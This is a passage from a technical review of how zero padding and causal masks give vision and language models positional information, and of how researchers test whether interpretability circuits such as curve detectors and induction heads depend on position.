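Zero padding can also give a transformer information about position. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat them as tokens. They normally have no causal mask, so without a positional encoding they are permutation equivariant. In *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers*, Chu, Tian and colleagues (2021) gave such a model information about position through a zero-padded convolution. After the first transformer block, they put the tokens back into their 14 × 14 grid, applied a 3 × 3 convolution to each channel separately and added the result to the tokens.

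They trained a small model with about 6 million parameters on ImageNet and compared several sources of position:

| Source of position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Relative encoding | 70.5% |
| Convolution without padding | 70.5% |
| Learned absolute encoding | 72.2% |
| Convolution with zero padding | 72.4% |
| Learned absolute and relative encodings | 72.4% |

This fits the theory very well. The unpadded convolution provides only relative position and does as well as a relative encoding. Zero padding adds absolute position, and the model then does as well as one with both kinds of encoding. However, some of the 1.9-point difference could come from missing outputs, because an unpadded 3 × 3 kernel has no output for the outermost 52 of the 196 patches.

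Other tests make it unlikely that the convolution helped mainly by adding parameters. A convolution with fixed random weights still gave 71.3 per cent accuracy. Twelve layers with 1 × 1 kernels, which have far more parameters but can't combine neighbouring patches, gave only 68.6 per cent. In a later version of the paper, Chu and colleagues fed the convolution's output only to the queries and keys, so it could affect where the model attended but not the values it read. Accuracy was again 71.3 per cent.

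The location signal in this model is coarse. On a blank image, one zero-padded 3 × 3 convolution can produce only nine different vectors: one for each corner, one for each side and one for the interior. Unmasked attention then gives identical tokens identical outputs, so the 144 interior patches stay identical to one another through every later layer. Adding a convolution after each of the first five blocks reduces this group to the central 16 patches. Accuracy rose to 73.4 per cent with five convolutions, although they also supply more information about relative position.

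A coarse signal may be enough for ImageNet. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model needs absolute position mainly to find the centre of the image, where the labelled object usually is.

Accuracy was only 70.6 per cent with the convolution before the first transformer block rather than after it. Padding reaches equally far in both cases, so its reach can't explain the difference. The paper attributes the difference to each token already containing information from the whole image after the first block. A 27 × 27 kernel, which covers the whole grid from any patch, reached 72.5 per cent even before the first block. But it also compares patches at many more distances, so this test doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of relative position.

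Several later models adopted the idea. *PVT v2* (2021) and the model in *Fast Vision Transformers with HiLo Attention* (2022) replaced their positional encodings with a zero-padded 3 × 3 convolution in every feed-forward layer. The image generator SANA also has no explicit positional encoding, and *Consistent and Controllable Image Animation with Motion Linear Diffusion Transformers* (2025) attributes SANA's positional information to its convolutions.

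However, most vision transformers still use explicit position encodings. *Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) lists learned absolute encodings, relative biases and rotary encodings as the usual choices, and tries to do without them by training a model to predict each patch's coordinates. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, found that models with absolute encodings store position in features for particular rows and columns. Models with rotary encodings build up position inside attention, and rebuild it when the researchers withhold it.

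### An image generator with both mechanisms

An image generator that removes noise from all patches at once doesn't need a causal mask, so adding one shows what positional information the mask provides. In *LEDiT*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) removed the positional encoding from a pretrained diffusion transformer, then added causal attention in every second layer, a zero-padded convolution at the input, or both. They fine-tuned each version on images 256 pixels wide, then used it to generate images 512 pixels wide. They scored the results by FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

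| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Neither | 378.95 |
| Causal attention | 286.01 |
| Zero-padded convolution | 130.91 |
| Both | 35.86 |

Without the causal mask or the convolution, the model produced images that looked like noise. With causal attention alone, objects had coherent structure but lacked fine detail. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mask provides a rough global order and the convolution distinguishes neighbouring patches. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the attention output at position $i$ falls as $1/(1+i)$, and they found this pattern in a trained model. Chi and colleagues derived nearly the same rate for language models. At the end of a 1,024-token image, neighbouring variances differ by only 0.1 per cent, which would explain the missing detail.

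The results don't show how much of the convolution's benefit came from padding, because the comparison didn't include an unpadded convolution, which would also distinguish neighbouring patches. The versions also started from weights trained with a positional encoding, so the score of 378.95 may partly reflect the disruption of removing that encoding.

FID also depended on the choice of mask. With a one-dimensional mask, which lets each patch attend only to itself and the patches before it in reading order, FID was 62.49. The best two-dimensional mask, which hides an area towards the lower right, reached 35.86. The paper says that two-dimensional masks outperform the one-dimensional mask, but one of the three two-dimensional masks scored 89.77, which is worse than the one-dimensional result.

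### What carries over from one case to the other

With both padding and a causal mask, we should expect a network's computation to vary most near the marked edge. The theory of shrinking averages seems to apply to images as well as text, provided the model has a causal mask.

Uniform inputs are a good test for padding but not for the causal mask. A blank image exposes the effect of padding because nothing else distinguishes one location from another. Repeating one word throughout a text is the equivalent for a language model, but it removes the differences between tokens that causal attention needs to tell positions apart. Without a start token, a model could treat every position in the repeated text alike and still depend on position in ordinary text.

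Similarity between neighbours also needs different controls in the two cases. Mannes found that nearby patches had more similar vectors even in vision transformers with no positional encoding or causal mask. Shuffling the patches removed the pattern, so it had come from the images' content. In causal transformers, the mask can produce such a pattern even from random tokens.

Remedies for padding don't transfer easily to the causal mask either. Alsallakh and colleagues could replace the zeros in their traffic-light detector with mirrored pixels, but a language model has no equivalent replacement for its mask. Researchers can add text before a passage to move it away from the start, but later tokens can attend to the added text, so both its content and its length may affect the result.

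## Which circuits assumed to be position-independent have been found to depend on position?

Researchers describe curve detectors and induction heads, two of the best-known circuits in interpretability research, without mentioning where in the input they operate.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 as variants of one algorithm. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A "neuron" here is a whole feature map, so one explanation covers the entire image. Cammarata and colleagues checked the explanation on artificial drawings and on photographs, more than 800 of which one of them labelled by hand. They report that the neurons respond to curves of many radii and largely ignore colour, brightness and texture, but they don't include location in that list.

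An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes the pattern as A B … A → B. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the circuit as two attention heads, the first in an earlier layer than the second. Suppose a text has "cat sat" at positions 2 and 3, and "cat" again at position 20. The first head, a previous-token head, records at position 3 that the preceding token was "cat". At position 20, the induction head matches the current token to that record, attends to position 3 and raises the probability of "sat". With 500 more tokens at the front, the same steps would link positions 520 and 503, because the description uses only offsets, such as "the token before" and "the token after the earlier copy".

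*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

Recent work still describes attention heads by offset. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) identifies a previous-token head by its average attention to the preceding token over many inputs. This average could hide a difference in how the head attends at early and late tokens.

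### Filters that detect padding

Padding can change a curve detector's inputs near the image border. According to the formulas of Araujo, Norris and Sim, a curve detector in InceptionV1's layer 3b has a receptive field about 91 pixels wide. In a 224-pixel image, only about the central 17 × 17 of the layer's 28 × 28 cells have receptive fields that contain no padding.

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues looked for filters that detect padding. They passed photographs through three trained classifiers and recorded each filter's outputs in the top row, bottom row, left column, right column and centre. They compared each border's outputs with the centre's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of border outputs and the share of centre outputs below that value. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same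 and 1 when they don't overlap.

An ordinary edge detector can also score highly, because padding resembles an edge and most of a photograph doesn't. Suppose a filter outputs 5 on any edge and 0 elsewhere. A border of ten cells has ten 5s, while a centre of 100 cells might have ten 5s and ninety 0s, which gives a statistic of 0.9. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, using only as many centre outputs as the border has cells and choosing either the highest or the lowest. In this example they would keep the ten 5s, and the statistic would drop to 0. If the filter instead output 8 at the padding, both comparisons would give 1. The researchers counted a filter as padding-aware if it scored above 0.5 in both.

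| Classifier | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters examined |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

The count depends a great deal on the threshold, and at 0.4 instead of 0.5, ResNet-50 has 193 such filters. The method also leaves out filters that get position information from an earlier layer. For example, one filter in ResNet-50 responded distinctively in the second row from the top, where its 3 × 3 kernel doesn't touch the padding. This response disappeared when the researchers replaced the zeros with reflected pixels. The same change made two padding-aware filters respond at the border much as they did in the centre, so the zero padding clearly caused the distinctive responses in these examples.

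GoogLeNet is another name for the InceptionV1 design. Its first six layers with kernels wider than one pixel, which end at 3b, contained 0, 8, 2, 1, 0 and 0 padding-aware filters. The method found none in the curve detectors' own layer but 11 in layers that feed into it. These counts don't show whether a curve detector responds differently near the border, and they come from a separately trained copy of the network.

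To find out how much the filters matter, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched only ResNet-50's 81 padding-aware filters to reflection padding, without retraining the network. As a control, they did the same to 81 randomly chosen filters spread over the same layers. They then added up the probability that each version gave to each class over 50,000 validation photographs. Switching the padding-aware filters raised the total for "cheetah" by 10 per cent and lowered the total for "drum" by 9 per cent. About 210 of the 1,000 classes changed by more than 5 per cent, while the control affected only a few.

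However, only 67 of the 5,000 photographs whose outputs changed most got a different predicted label. The predictions for the 30 most affected were wrong both before and after the switch.

The control shows that these filters are more sensitive than others to the type of padding, as expected, because the researchers selected them for responding to it. It doesn't show that the network uses their signal well. Switching the padding type also gives later layers border values unlike those in training, which could shift the probabilities even if the original signal served no purpose. The blind spots in the traffic-light detector are a clearer case of padding causing a wrong answer.

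### Position neurons and features with learned encodings

In a transformer's feed-forward layers, a neuron is a single hidden unit. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activity depends on position in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded whether each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. If $f_p$ is how often a neuron is active at position $p$ and $f$ is its average over all $T$ positions, the mutual information between activity and position is

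$$I=\frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

A neuron that is active in half of all texts at every position scores 0, while one that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69, using natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues counted neurons that scored above 0.05. This threshold excludes neurons that detect only the very start of a text. For example, a neuron that is always active at the first ten tokens and never afterwards scores only 0.03, even though its activity depends entirely on position.

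Some of the position neurons that Voita and colleagues found were active over several separate ranges of positions. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten such neurons had the same pattern shifted by different amounts, and together they covered every position. Neurons with several active ranges were the most common kind in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. Position neurons in the larger models had simpler patterns, such as activity only before or after a certain point. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on exact absolute position. They compared only one family of models, all with learned position encodings.

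In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found similar neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. They compared five copies trained from different random starting weights, and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in all five over 100 million tokens. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold. Some of these were position neurons, mostly in the first three layers. Because they recur across training runs, they probably aren't accidents of one set of starting weights.

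Neither study shows what later layers do with position neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) comes closer by setting the outputs of all universal neurons to zero. This changed the model's predictions, most of all when the neurons were in early layers, while zeroing the other neurons had little effect. But position neurons are only one type of universal neuron, so the result doesn't measure their contribution.

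OPT and GPT-2 have learned position encodings, which are the obvious source of the position neurons' information. Their causal masks might also contribute after the first attention layer, but the existence of these neurons is not evidence that they do.

*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examined a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAE's input was the sum of GPT-2's token and position embeddings, before any attention layer, so the causal mask could not affect it. Only about 50 of the SAE's 24,576 features were positional, and these were almost entirely separate from the features for particular tokens. The first few positions each had at least one feature to themselves, while later positions shared features.

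The SAE was trained on texts of 128 tokens, and its features became unreliable beyond that length. A feature for arrows, for example, also responded to the word fragment "leep" late in a text, so anyone who checked it only on short texts would have described it wrongly. This is a failure of the SAE rather than GPT-2, because the SAE was never trained on the later position vectors. Chughtai and Lau call their study informal and add that SAEs for Pythia, a family of models with rotary encodings, don't seem to have the same problem.

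*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes some GPT-2 heads that move a marker of absolute position from one token to another. In others, position affects how much attention goes to the start token, so the head's output varies with position even though the value it reads there doesn't. The paper attributes both effects to the learned position vectors, on the grounds that GPT-2 has no other source of position information. This overlooks the causal mask, which can lower the start token's share of attention as the prefix grows. Repeating the analysis with the same position vector for every token would separate the two sources.

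### Position neurons without an encoding

Voita and colleagues also trained two 125-million-parameter models on the same 3 billion tokens of web text, one with learned positional encodings and one without (NoPE). The NoPE model developed many strong position neurons too. The causal mask is the only part of that model that treats positions differently, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to tracing position-dependent components to the mask.

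The NoPE transformer had no neurons active over several separate ranges of positions. Most of its position neurons indicated roughly whether a token came before or after some point. This fits the theory that averages over the prefix give a clear signal early on and a coarser one later. But the model with encodings developed the more precise neurons only between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches, so a NoPE transformer might also need longer training.

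To show that position neurons are part of a circuit that gets position from the mask, researchers would have to identify the attention heads that supply the position, the neurons that detect it and the later components that use it, then show that altering the signal changes the computation. None of these studies does this for the mask alone. The neurons might also respond partly to wording, since the opening of a text differs from its middle. Testing encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code makes that less likely, but a text of random tokens would be a stricter test.

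### What averaging over positions hides

Researchers also find circuits automatically, by estimating how much each connection in a model contributes to its answer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods lose information when they combine a connection's effects at different positions.

One test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers run the model on this prompt and on a version with unrelated names. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the original prompt and $z_u^*$ its output on the altered one. If $M$ is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", replacing the signal from $u$ to a later component $v$ changes $M$ by approximately

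$$(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\nabla_v M.$$

The gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive $M$ is to small changes in the input to $v$. A method that ignores position adds up these effects over all tokens. A made-up example with five tokens shows what can go wrong:

| Connection | Effect at tokens 1 to 5 | Sum | Largest single effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, −9, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 |
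| C | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 |

B ranks first and A last when their effects are summed, but they swap places when ranked by largest single effect, because A's effects cancel in the sum while B's small effects add up.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in the smallest GPT-2. To measure cancellation, they ranked connections twice, once letting positive and negative effects offset each other across positions and once not. To measure overestimation, they compared rankings by the total size of the effects with rankings by the largest effect at any position. The table gives the share of top-ranked connections in one list that were missing from the other. The control columns compare lists that the same method produced from different subsets of the data.

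| Connections kept | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

So ignoring position misplaces some important connections, but more than four fifths of each list stays the same. The effect on circuit size was larger. In a task where GPT-2 has to fill in a year later than the one given, position-aware circuits agreed with the full model about as well as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. This is partly because a circuit that ignores position has to include each chosen connection at every token. Position-aware circuits were also smaller for the same level of agreement in Llama-3-8B, a larger model with rotary encodings.

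These results don't show that the circuits depend on absolute position. A connection may matter at the second "John" and not at "store" because the tokens and their contexts differ. This can also happen in a position-independent circuit, which only has to behave the same way when the local input is the same.

In the year task, every prompt has the same number of tokens, so the task can't separate a word's role from its absolute position. For other tasks, Haklay and colleagues divided prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another could both count as the subject. Circuits defined over these spans still matched the model well, although the same role could fall at slightly different positions. This suggests that role matters more than absolute position when positions shift by a few tokens, but it isn't evidence about shifts of a thousand.

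### Three ways to depend on position

These cases have different consequences for a circuit's description. Let $x$ be the local input to a circuit and $p$ its position.

| Dependence | Output | What a description has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Passes position along | $f(x)$, with $p$ carried beside it | The computation $f$, and a note that $p$ is also present |
| Varies in strength | $g(p)\,f(x)$ | The computation $f$, and how its strength $g$ changes |
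| Reads position | $F(x,p)$ | What the circuit computes at different positions |

The GPT-2 heads that move a marker of position seem to pass it to later components. The same description of such a head could apply throughout the text, and position affects the answer only if those later components use the marker.

A circuit can also pass along a position within a sentence. Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* describes part of the circuit that answers the prompt about Mary and John as tracking both the right name and its position. Specifying one of two possible positions takes one bit, compared with about ten bits for one name out of a thousand. This doesn't require absolute position, because the circuit could still track which of the two names came first if the whole sentence moved further into a text.

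Induction heads illustrate how the mask can change a circuit's strength. Suppose an induction head gives the correct earlier token an attention score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. Softmax then gives the correct token a weight of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+t-1)$ when there are $t$ tokens so far:

| Tokens so far | Weight on the correct token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 68.8% |
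| 100,000 | 18.1% |

The head attends most to the correct token at every length, so the description by offsets still correctly identifies where it attends, but its effect on the prediction becomes much weaker as the text gets longer. The same dilution reduces the share of attention that an attention sink receives, and it happens with any positional encoding that leaves the scores unchanged. Training could compensate by raising the correct token's score later in the text. The calculation is therefore a reason to measure the effect, but it doesn't show that induction heads in deployed models weaken this much.

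Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by choosing which tokens to study. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that reduce a head's output by making it attend more to the start token. They measured this effect only in the second half of each text, to avoid distortions from short prefixes. This precaution is reasonable, but their measurements don't show how the neurons behave near the beginning of a text.

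Padding-aware filters and position neurons read position directly, as do the GPT-2 heads whose attention to the start token changes with position. A circuit can also behave as though it reads position when none of its components takes position as an input. For example, if a head's output gradually weakens over the text and a later neuron responds only when that output exceeds a threshold, the neuron can stop responding at a certain point in the text.

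### Why researchers keep the assumption

One argument for still assuming that circuits are position-independent is that their weights are shared across positions, so any difference in a circuit's behaviour comes from its inputs. Researchers can therefore keep a single description of the circuit and add position as an input. This works well for a filter that responds to the bottom row of an image. It is less useful if the behaviour changes in many ways over a long text, because the description then loses the compactness that made the assumption useful.

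Another argument is that the effects are small. Changing the padding for ResNet-50's padding-aware filters altered few labels, and the padding can't reach every cell in a curve detector's layer. This argument is good for small features near the middle of an image, but weaker for language models with full causal attention, where the mask affects every token. Even if the effect changes very little from one late token to the next, it may differ more between token 100 and token 100,000.

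Researchers also offer these descriptions as approximations. *Curve Detectors* calls its account a "slightly simplified story" and reports that barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or curvature could change a neuron's response by several standard deviations, a larger problem than location. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* acknowledges that the earlier definition of an induction head was vague and covered a cluster of behaviours that tended to occur together. Compared with these uncertainties, ignoring position may be a minor simplification.

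Treating a circuit as position-independent is a useful approximation only if researchers know roughly how large the error is and where it grows. For padding, they can estimate the error by comparing the circuit's behavior at the border and in the interior of the same image. For the causal mask, much of the evidence on individual neurons and features comes from GPT-2 and OPT, which use learned position encodings and read at most 1,024 and 2,048 tokens respectively. That evidence gives little idea of the error at the hundred-thousandth token in a model with rotary encodings or no encodings.

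## How can one test whether a circuit depends on position?

The most direct test is to give a circuit the same local input in two places and compare what it computes. With images, a researcher can paste the same patch into two locations. The test is harder with text, because moving a passage later means adding words before it, which its tokens can attend to.

### Moving content within an image

One image test places an object at many locations on a larger canvas and records the circuit's response at each. If the response changes only where the circuit's receptive field includes padding, the padding is the likely cause. The test needs at least two canvas colours, because a canvas of zeros matches the padding in the first layer and weakens the edge signal.

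The equivariance error puts a number on the change. Let $f$ be the network up to the circuit and $T$ a shift. Then

$$E=\frac{\lVert f(Tx)-T f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. For example, suppose a seven-pixel view shows part of a longer scene that is 1 everywhere except for a single 3. The kernel is (1, 1, 1) with zero padding, and the scene moves one pixel to the right, from 1 1 1 3 1 1 1 to 1 1 1 1 3 1 1.

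| | Cell 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, then apply | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Apply, then shift | – | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Difference | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The error over the six cells that both versions contain is $\sqrt2/\sqrt{97}$, or 14 per cent. All of it comes from two cells next to the edge, and only a map of the differences would show this.

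### Separating borders from aliasing

A network can also fail to be equivariant far from any border. For example, a layer that keeps every second cell turns 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 into 0 0 0 0, but if the pattern moves by one cell, the layer outputs 1 1 1 1. This is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling rate appears as a false, coarser pattern.

One can separate the two causes by choosing the size of the shift and the cells. A classifier that halves its maps five times samples the image every 32 pixels, so shifting the image by a multiple of 32 pixels preserves the alignment.

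| | Shift by a multiple of 32 pixels | Any other shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cells the padding can reach | Border effects | Border effects and aliasing |
| Cells it cannot reach | No error, apart from rounding | Aliasing |

This assumes that every layer is local, with no step that averages over the whole map. The image also has to be large enough. Padding can affect all but the central cell of VGG-16's final map with a 224-pixel image, and all but the central 8 × 8 cells with a 448-pixel image.

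### The Lie derivative

A test that shifts the input by whole pixels can miss aliasing. On a ring of eight cells, a wave that repeats seven times gives the same samples as a wave that repeats once. When the real wave moves right by a fraction of a cell, the sampled wave moves left by seven times as much. When the real wave moves right by one cell, the sampled wave moves left by seven, which on this ring is the same as moving right by one. The two movements then match, so the test finds no error.

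Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, therefore used shifts far smaller than a pixel. They shift the input by $t$, apply the network, shift the output back and see how fast the result changes:

$$\mathcal L f(x)=\lim_{t\to0}\frac{T_{-t}\,f(T_t x)-f(x)}{t}.$$

A classifier's output has no location, so it doesn't need to be shifted back. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images.

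The nonlinearity ReLU illustrates what the measure detects. If two neighbouring pixels have values −1 and 1, interpolation gives 0 halfway between them, and ReLU leaves it at 0. If ReLU is applied first, the values become 0 and 1, and interpolation gives 0.5. For a shift by a whole pixel, the order would make no difference.

The derivative also obeys the chain rule, so the total error is the sum of each layer's own error, magnified or reduced by the layers after it. Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error in convolutional networks to downsampling and nonlinearities. They also compared 410 pretrained classifiers and found that more accurate models were more equivariant. Convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers of the same accuracy.

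This measure can miss a circuit's dependence on position. A tiny shift hardly changes an object's distance from the border, so a response that changes gradually across the image has a small derivative everywhere, even if it differs greatly between the edge and the centre. The researchers also used reflection to fill the gap that shifting left at the image's edge, which keeps the edge looking natural. They describe the derivative as only a proxy for equivariance to large shifts, although tests with shifts of up to 10 pixels gave similar trends.

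### A generator with a margin

In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) tried to remove every source of location information from an image generator. In StyleGAN2, details such as fur stayed at fixed pixels while the animal moved. The new design, StyleGAN3, replaces StyleGAN2's learned 4 × 4 input with sine waves, which continue past any border. Each layer computes a canvas with a 10-pixel margin around the picture and crops its output to the size of that canvas, so edge effects start outside the picture. A wider margin made no noticeable difference.

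To measure equivariance, they shifted the input, compared the result with a shifted copy of the original image and used only the region that both images contain. They expressed the mean squared error (MSE) in decibels, with pixel values running from −1 to 1:

$$\text{EQ-T}=10\log_{10}\frac{2^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

The last column below converts this to a typical pixel error, as a share of the full range. Each version builds on the one before.

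| Version | EQ-T | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with sine-wave input | 16.23 | 15.4% |
| Random noise inputs removed | 15.81 | 16.2% |
| Generator simplified | 19.47 | 10.6% |
| Margin and better upsampling | 24.62 | 5.9% |
| Filtered nonlinearities | 30.60 | 3.0% |
| Lower filter cutoffs | 43.90 | 0.6% |
| StyleGAN3-T | 63.01 | 0.07% |
| StyleGAN3-R | 66.65 | 0.05% |

The margin was added in the same step as a better upsampling filter, so we can't tell from the table how much the border contributed. Most of the later gains came from suppressing aliasing. Aliasing can supply an absolute coordinate even without a border. Karras and colleagues point out that crude upsampling lets a network distinguish odd pixels from even ones, and that repeating this at every scale is enough to reconstruct the coordinate. Each doubling of the resolution effectively adds one binary digit to the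 coordinate.

A test that removes one source of positional information at a time can miss that source's effect while others remain. Removing the noise inputs early in StyleGAN3's development didn't improve equivariance, but putting them back into the finished StyleGAN3-T lowered its equivariance score from 63.01 to 24.46.

### Retraining with another padding

Swapping the padding in a trained network exposes it to unfamiliar values. Retraining with the new padding avoids this, but it produces a different network, which may not contain the same circuit. A second network trained with zero padding from new random weights therefore serves as a control, showing how much circuits differ between training runs when the padding stays the same. The two tests have opposite weaknesses, so a result that holds in both is more convincing than a result from only one.

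### Shifting the indices of a text

A researcher can change the index that a language model's positional encoding assigns to each token without changing the text. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) added the same number to every index, so that a sentence could begin at index 101 with no text before it. The paper tested how well GPT-2, OPT, RoBERTa and BART, which all have learned absolute encodings, could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. All but RoBERTa did much worse after the shift. For more than 70 per cent of sentences, GPT-2's perplexity was lowest with no shift.

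The test isolates the explicit position encoding because the words and the number of tokens before each word stay the same. Sinha and colleagues got better results when the special token at the start kept its usual index. In a rotary model, keeping that index would ruin the test by increasing the distance between the token and the rest of the text.

They considered the method inapplicable to relative encodings, because the shift leaves all distances between tokens unchanged. Models with such encodings are therefore a useful control. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, shifted the position indices of 33 public models, using 32-bit arithmetic. Across the 21 models with rotary or ALiBi encodings, 40 of 948,000 answers changed. The twelve models with learned encodings lost between 13 and 52 percentage points of accuracy at a shift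 of 256. Inserting a gap of 64 positions in the middle of the prompt, which does change distances, changed accuracy under all three encodings, by up to 44 points.

Errors from low precision can look like a position effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, found that shifting the position indices changed attention in LLaMA-2-7B, a rotary model, when it ran in bfloat16. The change mostly involved the first token and disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. In the ALiBi models that Zhang and colleagues tested, a shift of 1,024 in bfloat16 worsened results by 28 to 36 points.

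A rotary model can pass this test even if its circuits depend on position, because each token still has the same number of tokens before it and the causal mask still has the same effect. The training method in *SHAPE* (2021) has the same limitation. It adds a random offset to all the indices in each training sequence, which discourages the model from using absolute indices but doesn't remove the mask's signal.

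### Changing the length of the prefix

Testing the causal mask's effect requires adding tokens before the passage. In exact arithmetic, shifting every position index by the same amount can't change a rotary model's attention scores, so any change that depends on the prefix's length must come from the mask or the added content.

Content can easily dominate. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of filler, the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were:

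| Filler | Median loss of log-probability on the right answer |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.004 |
| The same numbers, hidden from attention | 1.20 |
| Other sentences about secret codes | 4.76 |

Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. A circuit tested only with such filler would seem to depend strongly on position.

The middle row is relevant to an earlier claim. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid the filler from attention to remove all distraction, and still found a drop of at least 7.9 per cent with 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu objects that hidden filler leaves a long gap in the indices, which models don't encounter in training. The gap test by Zhang and colleagues supports this objection. But neutral filler can also do harm, as when 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same Qwen model's accuracy on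 multiple-choice questions from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent. Liu's retrieval results also come from a single artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

### Moving or replacing the first token

A longer prefix also puts the passage further from the start token, which may serve as a reference point. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, moved that token in two rotary models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. When they put it at position 8, an attention sink formed there. Replacing it with a random uncommon word nearly eliminated the sink in Llama and weakened it less reliably in Mistral. So in these models the sink follows the token rather than the position. Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no start token, used whatever word came first as the sink.

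They also measured how far attention scores depend on absolute position. They first fitted the scores with one free number for each distance between tokens, then added the two tokens' absolute positions and recorded how much more of the variance the fit explained, an increase they call leakage. Without the causal mask, leakage fell to between 9 and 35 per cent of its original value in three models. Replacing the start token's embedding then removed 40 per cent of the remaining leakage at the first five positions of Llama-3.2-3B.

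These interventions are drastic, because a model trained with a mask has never attended to later tokens, and removing the sink redistributes a large share of attention at every position. The level of a circuit's output will probably change whether or not the circuit depends on position, so the test is whether the difference in output between a short and a long prefix changes.

### A worked design

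The following design combines these tests for an induction circuit in a rotary model. It is an illustration, not a reported experiment.

Each input consists of a start token, some filler, and a test segment of 20 random words repeated in the same order. At the tenth word of the second copy, the induction head should attend to the eleventh word of the first copy. The filler has 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens. An offset added to every index, including the start token's, lets prefixes of different lengths put the segment at the same index:

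| Filler tokens | Segment starts at index 12 | At index 102 | At index 1,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Offset 0 | Offset 90 | Offset 990 |
| 100 | – | Offset 0 | Offset 900 |
| 1,000 | – | – | Offset 0 |

Only the index changes along the top row, and only the prefix changes down the last column. The researcher runs all six combinations in 32-bit arithmetic with three kinds of filler: random common words, ordinary prose, and text that repeats the test words followed by the wrong words.

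For each run, the researcher records the head's score for the correct token, its attention weight after the softmax, and how much switching off the head lowers the probability of the right answer. All three are necessary. In Liu's experiment, the model's answers barely got worse until attention to the evidence had fallen to about 0.35, and then they got worse quickly.

The score and the weight together show whether a response is weaker only because attention is diluted across more tokens. Suppose the correct token's score exceeds every other score by 7. If there are 41, 131 or 1,031 tokens up to the tenth word of the second copy, the weight there should be 96, 89 or 52 per cent, even if the head treats every position alike.

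| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Output changes with the index alone | An error in the set-up, such as rounding or a start token left behind (with learned encodings, the circuit uses the index) |
| Output changes with prefix length, by a similar amount for both neutral fillers | The mask or the distance from the start token |
| Output changes only with the misleading filler | Competing content |
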